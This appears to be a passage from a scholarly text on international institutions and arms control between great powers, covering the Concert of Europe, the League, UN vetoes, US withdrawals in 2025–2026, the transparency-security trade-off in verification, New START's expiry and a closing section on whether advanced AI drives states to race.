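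In *Following the Flag or Following the Charter?*, Beardsley and Schmidt (2012) tested whether the UN's efforts in crises follow the private interests of the Security Council's five permanent members or follow its Charter, which would mean doing most where peace is in most danger. In more than 270 crises from 1945 to 2002, the severity of a crisis and the risk of escalation predicted the UN's involvement significantly better than the permanent members' private interests did. But involvement includes measures that require little commitment, such as appeals and mediation. The permanent members may also let the UN work on a severe crisis because they fear it themselves, and the overall pattern may not hold when one of them is the attacker.

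### The Concert of Europe

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to settle Europe's affairs, and they admitted France in 1818. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, had no staff or headquarters. Its main rule was that no great power should change the territorial settlement without consulting the others. No two of the five fought each other until Britain and France went to war with Russia in 1854.

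The strongest evidence that the Concert of Europe restrained a great power comes from Belgium. When the Belgians rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, France had a chance to gain a client state or even territory, and Prussia and Russia had reason to put the revolt down. Instead, the five powers held a conference in London, accepted Belgian independence and declared the new state neutral. The Belgians offered their throne to a son of the French king, but the king refused it on his behalf. In August 1831 a French army entered Belgium to repel a Dutch attack, and it withdrew within two months.

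Realists can explain much of this well. Britain threatened war if France stayed, and a Polish uprising kept the Russian army busy. The conference added a single forum where France could see that the other four powers would stand together, and where it could retreat by honouring a joint decision instead of yielding to a British threat. Keohane and Martin expect institutions to have this kind of effect, but it was useful only because the other powers were ready to fight.

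Historians disagree about the rest of the record. Paul Schroeder argued that the leaders of 1815 had changed the rules of European politics. Korina Kagan (1997) examined disputes over the declining Ottoman Empire between 1821 and 1841 and found that the powers mostly pursued their own advantage. The long peace is not decisive evidence either, because Europe's great powers also avoided war with one another from 1871 to 1914, when the Concert was much weaker.

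In 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman provinces on the Danube to force concessions from the sultan. The other four powers drafted a compromise in Vienna, which Russia accepted. The Ottomans demanded changes, and a leaked Russian memorandum then convinced Britain and France that Russia meant to read the text as a licence to interfere. The Concert's members still used its procedures but no longer trusted one another. No great power had overtaken another in the preceding years, but revolutions in 1848 had brought new leaders to power, including Napoleon III of France, who wanted to undo the settlement of 1815.

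### The League of Nations and Abyssinia

The League of Nations, founded in 1920, required far more of its members, because collective security obliges every state to treat an attack on any other as an attack on itself. Mearsheimer lists nine reasons to doubt that states would do this, including the difficulty of identifying the aggressor, loyalty to old friends and the temptation to let others do the fighting. He counts six serious tests of the League in the 1930s, all of which it failed. These failures refute the theory of collective security, which is more ambitious than Keohane and Martin's and which they do not defend.

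The League tried hardest to enforce its rules after Italy attacked Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) in October 1935. Within days, some fifty member states agreed that Italy, a permanent member of the League's Council, had broken those rules. In November they stopped lending to Italy and stopped buying its goods. But they kept selling it oil, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the press revealed that the British and French foreign ministers had drafted a plan to give Italy much of Abyssinia. Italian troops took the capital in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions in July.

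Britain and France had a realist motive for keeping sanctions weak, because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. But a purely realist policy would have meant no sanctions at all. The British government was responding partly to voters, more than 11 million of whom had taken part in an unofficial ballot on the League that ended in June 1935. About 10 million supported economic sanctions against an aggressor, but fewer than 7 million supported military ones. When the plan to divide Abyssinia leaked, public anger forced the British foreign secretary to resign.

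The League changed British policy through its supporters in Britain, but not enough to save Abyssinia. Britain's half-measures also helped to push Italy towards Germany. An institution may be worse than none if it can make a great power act against its strategy but cannot make it do enough to succeed.

### When a permanent member is a party

The founders of the UN wanted to keep the great powers in the organisation, so the Charter gives China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States a veto over the Security Council's decisions. The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on proposals for a peaceful settlement. This rule does not cover votes on sanctions or force, and the Council has rarely applied it. The legal scholar Thomas Franck described the Charter as a bargain in which states gave up force in return for collective protection, and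 judged that the UN had not provided that protection.

Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The General Assembly, where nobody has a veto, condemned the invasion by 141 votes to 5, but could not order anyone to act. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain wanted the Council's approval and spent months seeking it. When they could not win enough votes for a further resolution, they gave up and invaded without one.

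In 1956 Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt, which had nationalised the Suez Canal, and vetoed a Security Council call for a ceasefire. The General Assembly then created a peacekeeping force, and British and French troops had left by Christmas. The decisive pressure came from the United States, a stronger great power, which refused to help support the falling pound until Britain agreed to withdraw. The peacekeepers made withdrawal less humiliating and took over the job of separating the armies. No state was strong enough to restrain the United States in this way when it invaded Iraq in 2003, and none could restrain Russia in 2022 without more harm to itself than it would accept.

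### What a changing balance of power does to institutions

Institutions often change more slowly than the balance of power, which suggests that they do more than reflect it. China produces about a sixth of the world's output at market exchange rates but holds only about 6 per cent of the IMF's quotas, which largely determine votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and major changes need 85 per cent, so it can block them. Congress took five years to approve a modest reform agreed in 2010.

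In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), Phillip Lipscy argues that institutions adjust faster when dissatisfied members can go elsewhere. The World Bank competes with regional development banks and has adjusted its voting shares more readily than the IMF, which has few competitors. China's founding of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016, fits this account. Britain and other American allies joined the bank despite US objections. China competed for influence by creating a rival institution and writing rules for it, which is hardly self-help in the realist sense.

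Leaving an institution is a more direct sign of realist conduct. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas (2019) found about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945, which is few for seven decades. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when an important member had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause. In a 2025 book, they argue that states often threaten to leave, or do leave, to win reforms.

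Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted about 560 international organisations created between 1815 and 2015, and more than a third of them no longer exist. External shocks such as wars were a leading immediate cause of these closures, and young organisations with few members were the most vulnerable. Organisations that survive may still have little influence. Julia Gray (2018) judged that about 52 per cent of the economic organisations she studied were working and 10 per cent were dead. The remaining 38 per cent were "zombies", which still met and paid staff but made little progress towards their goals.

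### The American withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement on climate change. Both departures took effect a year later. In February 2025 he ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council, and in July his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, at the end of 2026.

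A memorandum of 7 January 2026 went much further. It directed the government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 31 belonging to the UN and 35 outside it. They fall into several kinds:

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Climate and environment | The UN's framework convention on climate change; the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Development and social policy | The UN's population fund; UN Women; the UN's trade and development body |
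| Law and democracy | The International Law Commission; the Venice Commission |
| Technical and commodity bodies | Study groups on cotton, and on lead and zinc |
| Security | The UN's register of conventional arms; an Asian agreement against piracy |

The withdrawals are less uniform than their number makes them look. The climate convention is a treaty, and a state leaves it one year after giving formal notice. Many of the UN bodies are offices or committees without separate membership, so leaving means no longer attending or paying. The list did not include the Security Council, NATO, the IMF, the World Bank or the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Washington kept its seat where it has a veto, a large share of the votes or a direct interest in security. Mearsheimer would expect that, but so would Keohane and Martin, who think states keep institutions that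 serve them.

The United States' retreat from international institutions has affected their budgets more visibly than their membership. The World Health Organization (WHO) cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth after losing the United States, its largest donor. The UN cut its regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent, largely because the United States had not paid its dues. Argentina also left the WHO, but few other states followed. In May 2025 WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement without the United States. This partly confirms Keohane's claim that institutions can outlast the support of the state that led them, although these institutions now have less money for their work.

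A US government intent on limiting China's gains would have had reason to stay in the World Health Organization, since leaving gave Beijing more influence there. In May 2025 China promised the organisation 500 million dollars over five years. The US order to leave did include a complaint that China paid far less than the United States despite its much larger population, which sounds like concern about relative gains.

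The shift in power between the two countries does not explain the timing either. The United States left UNESCO in 1984, returned in 2003, left in 2018 and returned in 2023. It left the Paris Agreement in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. The party in the White House often changed in those years, but the balance of power did not swing back and forth. At market exchange rates, China's economy was also smaller relative to America's in 2025 than in 2021. American domestic politics explains the pattern better than a power transition does, as one would expect from the later study of Article VIII.

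Researchers can use a withdrawal to run von Stein's test in reverse. If an institution had been restraining the United States, American conduct should change after it leaves, compared with that of similar states that stayed. If conduct had already changed, the departure may only have made an existing policy official. In July 2025, six months before its exit from the World Health Organization took effect, the United States rejected members' 2024 amendments to the international rules on reporting outbreaks.

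## Arms control between rivals over decisive weapons

Arms control means agreed limits between potential enemies on weapons, their deployment or their use. Vaynman has counted roughly 225 such agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year. Cases in which two strong rivals limited weapons they both valued are rarer still. Arming, by contrast, is nearly universal. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at 2.7 trillion dollars, or about 2.2 per cent of world output.

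Fearon's puzzle about war also applies to arms control. Two rivals with 100 tanks each are about as safe from each other as they would be with 50 each, but they are poorer. The usual explanation for why they don't agree to limits is that each fears the other would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that means to comply can let its rival inspect its forces. They ask why states so often refuse.

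### How inspection can wreck the deal it protects

Coe and Vaynman's model has two states, called Arvia and Belmar here. Arvia monitors Belmar, which might arm. In each period, Arvia either offers Belmar a share of what they dispute or takes a costly step against it, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Belmar decides whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to try to build a new weapon. An attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, Arvia learns of it at once and has to offer better terms from then on. If it fails, Arvia notices the attempt with probability τ.

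Without a deal, Belmar keeps inspectors out and tries to arm, and Arvia may fight to stop it. A deal saves these costs. Arvia can use the saving to reward Belmar for not arming, and can withdraw the reward if it catches Belmar cheating. A deal without inspectors, which relies on spies and satellites, is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

δ is the present value of a unit received next period, S is what the deal saves the two states together, W is what Belmar could get by fighting once it is armed, and V is what Belmar gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the largest reward Arvia can withdraw, times the chance that it detects cheating. The right side is Belmar's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying.

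In the earlier dispute over a province worth 10, fighting now is worth 6 to Arvia and 2 to Belmar, so peace saves 2. A new weapon would raise the value of fighting for Belmar from 2 to 5. If δ is 0.9 and an attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds half the time, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.25. The left side reaches 1.25 when τ is about 0.39, so if Arvia's satellites would spot only 20 per cent of failed attempts, no deal without inspectors can hold.

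Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. If inspectors learned only whether Belmar was arming, some level of access would always meet the requirement, no matter how tempting the weapon was or how slowly Arvia responded. But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also see how many guards it has and how little fuel it stores. The security requirement is that such knowledge must not give the monitoring state too large an advantage.

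Suppose inspectors would spot 70 per cent of failed attempts, and whatever else they learn shifts the value of fighting from Belmar to Arvia. A deal is still possible if Arvia's value rises from 6 to 6.3, but not if it rises to 7. In the second case, what Arvia could get by exploiting the inspections and what Belmar could get by expelling the inspectors and arming add up to about 10.4, including this period's revenue, and there is only 10 to share.

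This is the transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection strong enough to prove compliance may also expose military weaknesses. When the trade-off is severe, light inspection fails to reassure Arvia, heavy inspection endangers Belmar, and levels in between can do both because they already reveal too much and still detect too little. The underlying cause is again a commitment problem, since Arvia cannot credibly promise not to exploit what its inspectors saw.

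How much inspection a treaty needs depends on the limit it sets and the weapons it covers. A limit of a hundred warheads requires less inspection than a total ban, because a few hidden warheads matter far more when the other side has none. Limits on warships require less inspection than limits on cyber weapons, because cyber weapons can't be photographed from the air.

### Iraq, and what 40 per cent means

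After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman argue instead that Iraq obstructed the inspections because they endangered the regime. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the palaces that were big enough to conceal a laboratory. The CIA had penetrated the inspection teams while it was supporting plots to overthrow him. On captured recordings, he and his officials discuss the danger the inspections posed.

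Debs and Monteiro argued that no inspection could prove that Iraq had stopped. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have done so, as American investigators did after the invasion. They conclude that without the trade-off there would have been a deal and no war. That conclusion is doubtful, because the United States invaded in March 2003 without waiting for UN inspectors to finish. Iraq had readmitted them in November 2002, and they had carried out about 700 inspections, some at palaces. By the time of the invasion, Washington either wanted Saddam gone regardless or would not have believed a clean report.

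Coe and Vaynman's other two cases are the Cold War and the competition among the great powers between the world wars. The three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This figure includes arming that the trade-off did not cause. Governments also armed to conquer, to please voters and to deter third parties, and safer inspections would not have changed those motives.

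### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

How many secrets an inspection exposes depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost every military technology has a civilian relative. They ask how easily outsiders can tell the two apart, much as Jervis had asked about offensive and defensive weapons. They also ask how widely armies and companies use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely if a weapon resembles a civilian product, and a close look exposes more secrets if the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies as 29 cases because some technologies changed over time.

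| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites (2 cases): best prospects | Warships, aircraft, tanks and others (16 cases): deals with limited inspection or none |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear materials, chemical weapons and others (6 cases): some deals, often narrow or closely inspected | Cyber weapons, drones, later satellites and others (5 cases): almost no deals |

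"Dual Use Deception", by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, uses the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and which are so widely used that inspections would expose other military secrets. The paper expects artificial intelligence to belong to this group. Nuclear technology does not, because it has few uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty needs inspectors, but their visits reveal little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

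Space provides their best evidence, because the technology changed while the two superpowers remained rivals. In the 1960s American intelligence could distinguish scientific satellites from possible weapons, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 needed no inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. The first round stalled while the two sides were completing a missile treaty, before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, so worsening relations do not fully explain the failure.

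The comparison across technologies is less convincing. It covers only five cases, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments were reluctant to restrict because their economies depended on them. Also, when the coders judged how distinguishable each technology was, they already knew how the negotiations over it had ended.

### When doubt makes a deal possible

These obstacles change with how a rival's intentions look, as well as with technology. Vaynman argues that new uncertainty about a rival can help to bring about a deal. She means that a government is uncertain when it puts the chance of cheating near 50 per cent. A government that puts it at 90 per cent is as sure of its judgement as one that puts it at 10 per cent, and a new leader or a scandal in the rival state can push either of them towards 50.

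The earlier example of an arms treaty with a distrusted rival can illustrate the effect. The losses are again 5 if both arm, 1 if both comply, and 10 if the rival cheats, or 6 with early warning. Suppose that monitoring adds 0.5 to the loss.

| Chance that the rival will cheat | Expected loss with no deal | With an unmonitored deal | With a monitored deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
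| 40% | 5 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 5 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 9.1 | 6.0 |

If a state sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, an informal understanding is its best option. If doubt raises that estimate to 40 per cent, monitoring becomes worthwhile. Vaynman calls this hedging and expects such states to settle for mild measures, such as exchanging reports. If a state sees a 90 per cent chance of cheating, no deal is worth signing. If that estimate drops to 60 per cent, a monitored deal becomes worthwhile even though the rival will probably cheat. Vaynman calls this risking and expects it to involve intrusive inspection.

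Her main example of risking is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Each side had doubts about the other. While American officials argued about the new Soviet leaders, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers were studying Reagan's falling popularity, the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. Soviet leaders had reason to wonder whether a weakened president might now be serious about arms limits.

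The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could not track these missiles reliably because they travelled on trucks and could move at night. The United States had first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". Officials came to call this the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA advised doing without inspections altogether. American engineers then designed a scanner for the gate of a single Soviet missile factory. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 had identical first stages, according to Coe and Vaynman's online appendix, so the scanner measured the second stage through the closed canister and recorded nothing else.

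Soviet leaders also changed their minds. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the chief of the general staff objected to a related proposal for inspections because foreigners would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. The civilians outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the generals more than endanger the country. The two sides destroyed about 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001 as planned. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China.

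New doubts about Soviet aims, new leaders and a new scanner all arrived within about two years, so it is unclear from this treaty which mattered most. Soviet aims also became harder to read after Stalin died in 1953, but that doubt alone was not enough to bring about arms control. The superpowers signed their first arms control treaty only in 1959, and it covered Antarctica, where the Soviet Union accepted inspectors because it had no military secrets there to protect.

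### Battleships between the wars

In Washington in 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their largest warships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, they agreed to start no new battleships for ten years, and scrapped or cancelled dozens of existing ones. A 1930 treaty signed in London added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

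The interwar naval treaties did not provide for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one from spies or the press. Smaller violations were harder to catch, and several Japanese cruisers weighed far more than Japan declared. Coe and Vaynman argue that the excess weight mattered little compared with the number of ships.

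Japan had accepted a fleet three fifths the size of America's, which can still fit the idea that states refuse to fall behind. Lieshout's point about what happens without a deal applies here, because an unlimited race against a much larger economy would have left Japan further behind. In return for Japan's acceptance, Britain and the United States promised not to fortify most of their islands in the western Pacific.

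The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. Factories that made airliners could soon make bombers, and conscription could quickly turn civilians into soldiers. France insisted on inspections, which had worked in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused them. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France had found out, it might have stopped trusting Britain's guarantee against a German attack. The United States also feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

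The difference between ships and aircraft is good evidence for the trade-off, because the governments and the period are the same. Coe and Vaynman also looked for signs that governments had simply chosen to limit offensive weapons, and found few. Each government tended to call the arms it relied on defensive.

Japan left the naval treaties even though compliance was easy to verify. Japanese leaders who wanted naval equality and an empire in China gave notice in December 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later. The other signatories knew what Japan was doing but had no way to hold it to the old terms.

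### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN for the United States, which then had the world's only atomic bombs. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in producing atomic energy, beginning with the uranium mines. It would send inspectors everywhere, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would destroy its bombs once the system was working.

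The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, with states banning and destroying atomic weapons before discussing controls, and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. *Правила Судного дня* (2026), a history of nuclear arms control in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the American plan as an attempt to entrench the American monopoly.

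The United States and the Soviet Union may have failed to agree on controlling atomic weapons in 1946 partly because each asked the other to become vulnerable first. Under Baruch's timetable, the Soviet Union would have stopped its programme and opened its territory while the United States still had bombs, and inspections would have revealed targets for those bombs. Under the Soviet timetable, the United States would have disarmed without knowing what Soviet laboratories were doing. But this problem may not have decided the outcome, because Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that denied him one.

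### Missiles and the defences against them

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both superpowers' long-range missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections, but the Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials did not really want the inspections either, because inspectors might learn how American warheads would get past Soviet defences.

Eight years later, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) succeeded without inspectors. An interim agreement froze the number of missile silos and submarine launch tubes for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, a limit they later reduced to one. The reasoning was that a state with good missile defences might dare to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through them. The two sides checked compliance by satellite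 and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the success of the 1972 agreement, after the 1964 freeze proposal had failed, to better satellites. Satellites could count silos but not stored missiles, so the agreement limited launchers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the Americans had already identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962, but could not tell military rockets from space rockets because both used the same boosters and pads. By 1971 the military rockets were in silos, so the two could be told apart. A third explanation is that the balance of forces had changed. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved a large American lead, but by 1972 the two forces were roughly equal. All three changes happened in the same decade, so comparing these two negotiations cannot separate their effects.

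The launcher limits also did not cap the number of warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile and added thousands of warheads to their arsenals while keeping to the limits. The American Senate never approved a second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, but both sides largely observed it until 1986.

The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years and survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. In December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty to build missile defences against states such as North Korea. Russia was then much weaker than the Soviet Union had been and could do little in response. The withdrawal fits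 the realist expectation that a treaty between equals becomes less binding when one of them declines, though it came a decade after the decline began.

### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

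President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought germs slow and unpredictable, and the United States had nuclear weapons for retaliation. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, eventually employing tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

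The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of a great power, here the Soviet Union, signing a ban on a whole class of weapon and cheating on a large scale. It fits the idea of a dead zone well, because a fermenter for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and governments could see this in advance. It also shows how strong the trade-off can be once governments know about the cheating. Coe and Vaynman cite a history of the Soviet programme which reports that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons. In 2001 Washington rejected a draft inspection system for similar reasons, and the convention remains in force without one.

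### Has any great power given up a weapon it could not replace?

These cases might suggest that great powers give up powerful weapons only when something else can do the same job. The table compares that claim with the main examples.

| Weapon given up or limited | What its owners still had for the same job |
|---|---|
| Extra battleships, 1922 | The remaining battleships, cruisers, submarines and aircraft |
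| American biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear and chemical weapons |
| Nationwide missile defence, 1972 | Nothing that could stop a missile, but the ability to retaliate |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Bombers, submarines and longer-range missiles |
| Chemical weapons, under a 1993 treaty | Precise conventional weapons and nuclear weapons |

Missile defence is the best counterexample to the claim. For thirty years from 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, accepted that they could not protect their cities, although a working shield might have been decisive. But neither had such a shield in 1972, and it is easier to give up a weapon one hopes to build than one already in hand. A defender of the claim could also argue that the threat of retaliation replaced the shield. However, if retaliation counts as a substitute for defence, almost anything could count as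 a substitute, and no case could refute the claim.

A fair test would specify in advance what a weapon does and which existing weapons could do the same job. By that standard, the atomic bomb in 1946 is probably the only weapon here that was both decisive and irreplaceable, and the offer to give it up failed. The superpowers later made deep cuts, and the world stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, but each kept enough to destroy the other. South Africa dismantled its six finished bombs around 1990, as the threats it had built them against receded. It was not a great power, but its decision suggests that the level of threat matters as well as the lack of a substitute.

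So the claim has no clear exception among great powers, but very few cases have really tested it. It also does not rule out limits on the number, placement or use of a weapon, which most successful treaties have covered.

### The end of New START

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) was a limit of this kind. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitri Medvedev signed it in 2010, and it came into force the next year, as Good Authority's *Good to Know* recounts. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. They exchanged data twice a year, and each could inspect the other up to eighteen times a year at short notice. The host could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

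Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine, and adds that Russia kept to the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American research organisation, President Trump first said this sounded like a good idea. The Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026) reports that by January 2026 he had told the New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said he wanted a better agreement that would probably include other countries.

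New START expired on 5 February 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) noted reports that day that officials were close to a deal to keep some of its obligations. Trump instead posted that the treaty was badly negotiated and that experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

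By the five signs of realist behaviour, the two powers had moved towards concealment well before the treaty expired, and the move followed the war in Ukraine more closely than any shift in power between them. Washington's refusal of Putin's offer is harder to interpret. China's arsenal has grown from a few hundred warheads to at least 600, making a limit on only the United States and Russia less attractive to Washington, much as power transition theorists would expect. But the offer was for a single year, during which the United States could still have sought talks with China. It also included no inspections, so Washington would have had to rely on its own intelligence, as it had since 2023.

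### What the Shenzhen declaration promises

Only one of the four points in the joint declaration that Trump, Putin and Xi issued in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 concerns nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say that their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

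The peace declaration from the summit between Trump, Xi and Putin sets no limits on any arsenal and provides for no inspections or data exchange. It does not mention nuclear tests, missile defence or a successor to New START. Trump's stated aim for the meeting was denuclearisation, but the declaration contains no timetable for negotiations (Lotz, *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

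Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", two years before they signed the INF Treaty. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated the statement in January 2022, the month before Russia invaded Ukraine. It has preceded both a disarmament treaty and a major war, so it is a poor guide to what the states endorsing it will do next.

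The promise of a three-way dialogue is more significant, because earlier talks had broken down. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Washington ended its strategic stability talks with Moscow after the invasion. China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The declaration is therefore a small move towards cooperation. Xi also left out China's usual condition that the other two first make deep cuts, though he may not have dropped it. On the morning of the summit, Trump told Fox News that China answered requests for restraint by asking whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do.

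The trade-off is probably worse for China than it was for the Soviet Union in 1987. China has a smaller arsenal, so it depends more on keeping its missiles' locations secret, and it has never published how many warheads it has. A dialogue on risks could begin with measures that expose less. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1988 to announce launches of long-range missiles in advance, and Russia and China made a similar agreement in 2009. Such agreements need no inspectors because radars and satellites can detect unannounced launches.

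## Whether advanced AI pushes rivals towards zero-sum conduct

A breakthrough in artificial intelligence, unlike a missile launch, could happen without outsiders noticing, which is one reason many people expect great powers to treat each other's progress in AI as a threat. The pessimistic argument usually concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its premises are that the first state to build superintelligence could gain a decisive and lasting advantage, that this could happen quickly, and that rivals cannot check whether the other side is holding back. The conclusion is that each state must race, even if both would prefer that neither did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, grant the main premises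 at first but still conclude that racing is in nobody's interest.

### Could AI give one state a decisive advantage?

In this debate, a decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its owner to take control of everyone else. The best argument for expecting one is that AI able to do research could speed up all of science and engineering at once, including weapons development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade" is likely unless states agree to slow down. For comparison, an army of 1925 would have had little chance against an army of 2025.

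Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to conquering a rival great power. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to remove this obstacle. An attacker would have to destroy its rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate, or stop every weapon it launched, and the attacker could not rehearse either task under real conditions. The rival could add decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. So even a state with a far stronger economy and army could not safely invade a nuclear power.

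*Triple Risk* replies that people guessing what superintelligence could do to a nuclear arsenal may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. That is a reason for humility, but not evidence that a disarming strike is possible. A better objection is that Fearon's argument covers invasion more fully than pressure short of invasion. A state with a long lead in AI might extract concessions by withholding medicines, software or energy technology, and nuclear weapons would be poorly suited to countering that.

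Leaders may also act on false beliefs. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the book, points out that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike was possible.

### How long a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. A state might need to be many steps ahead, and it would still have to build drones and other weapons in large numbers, which takes factories and time.

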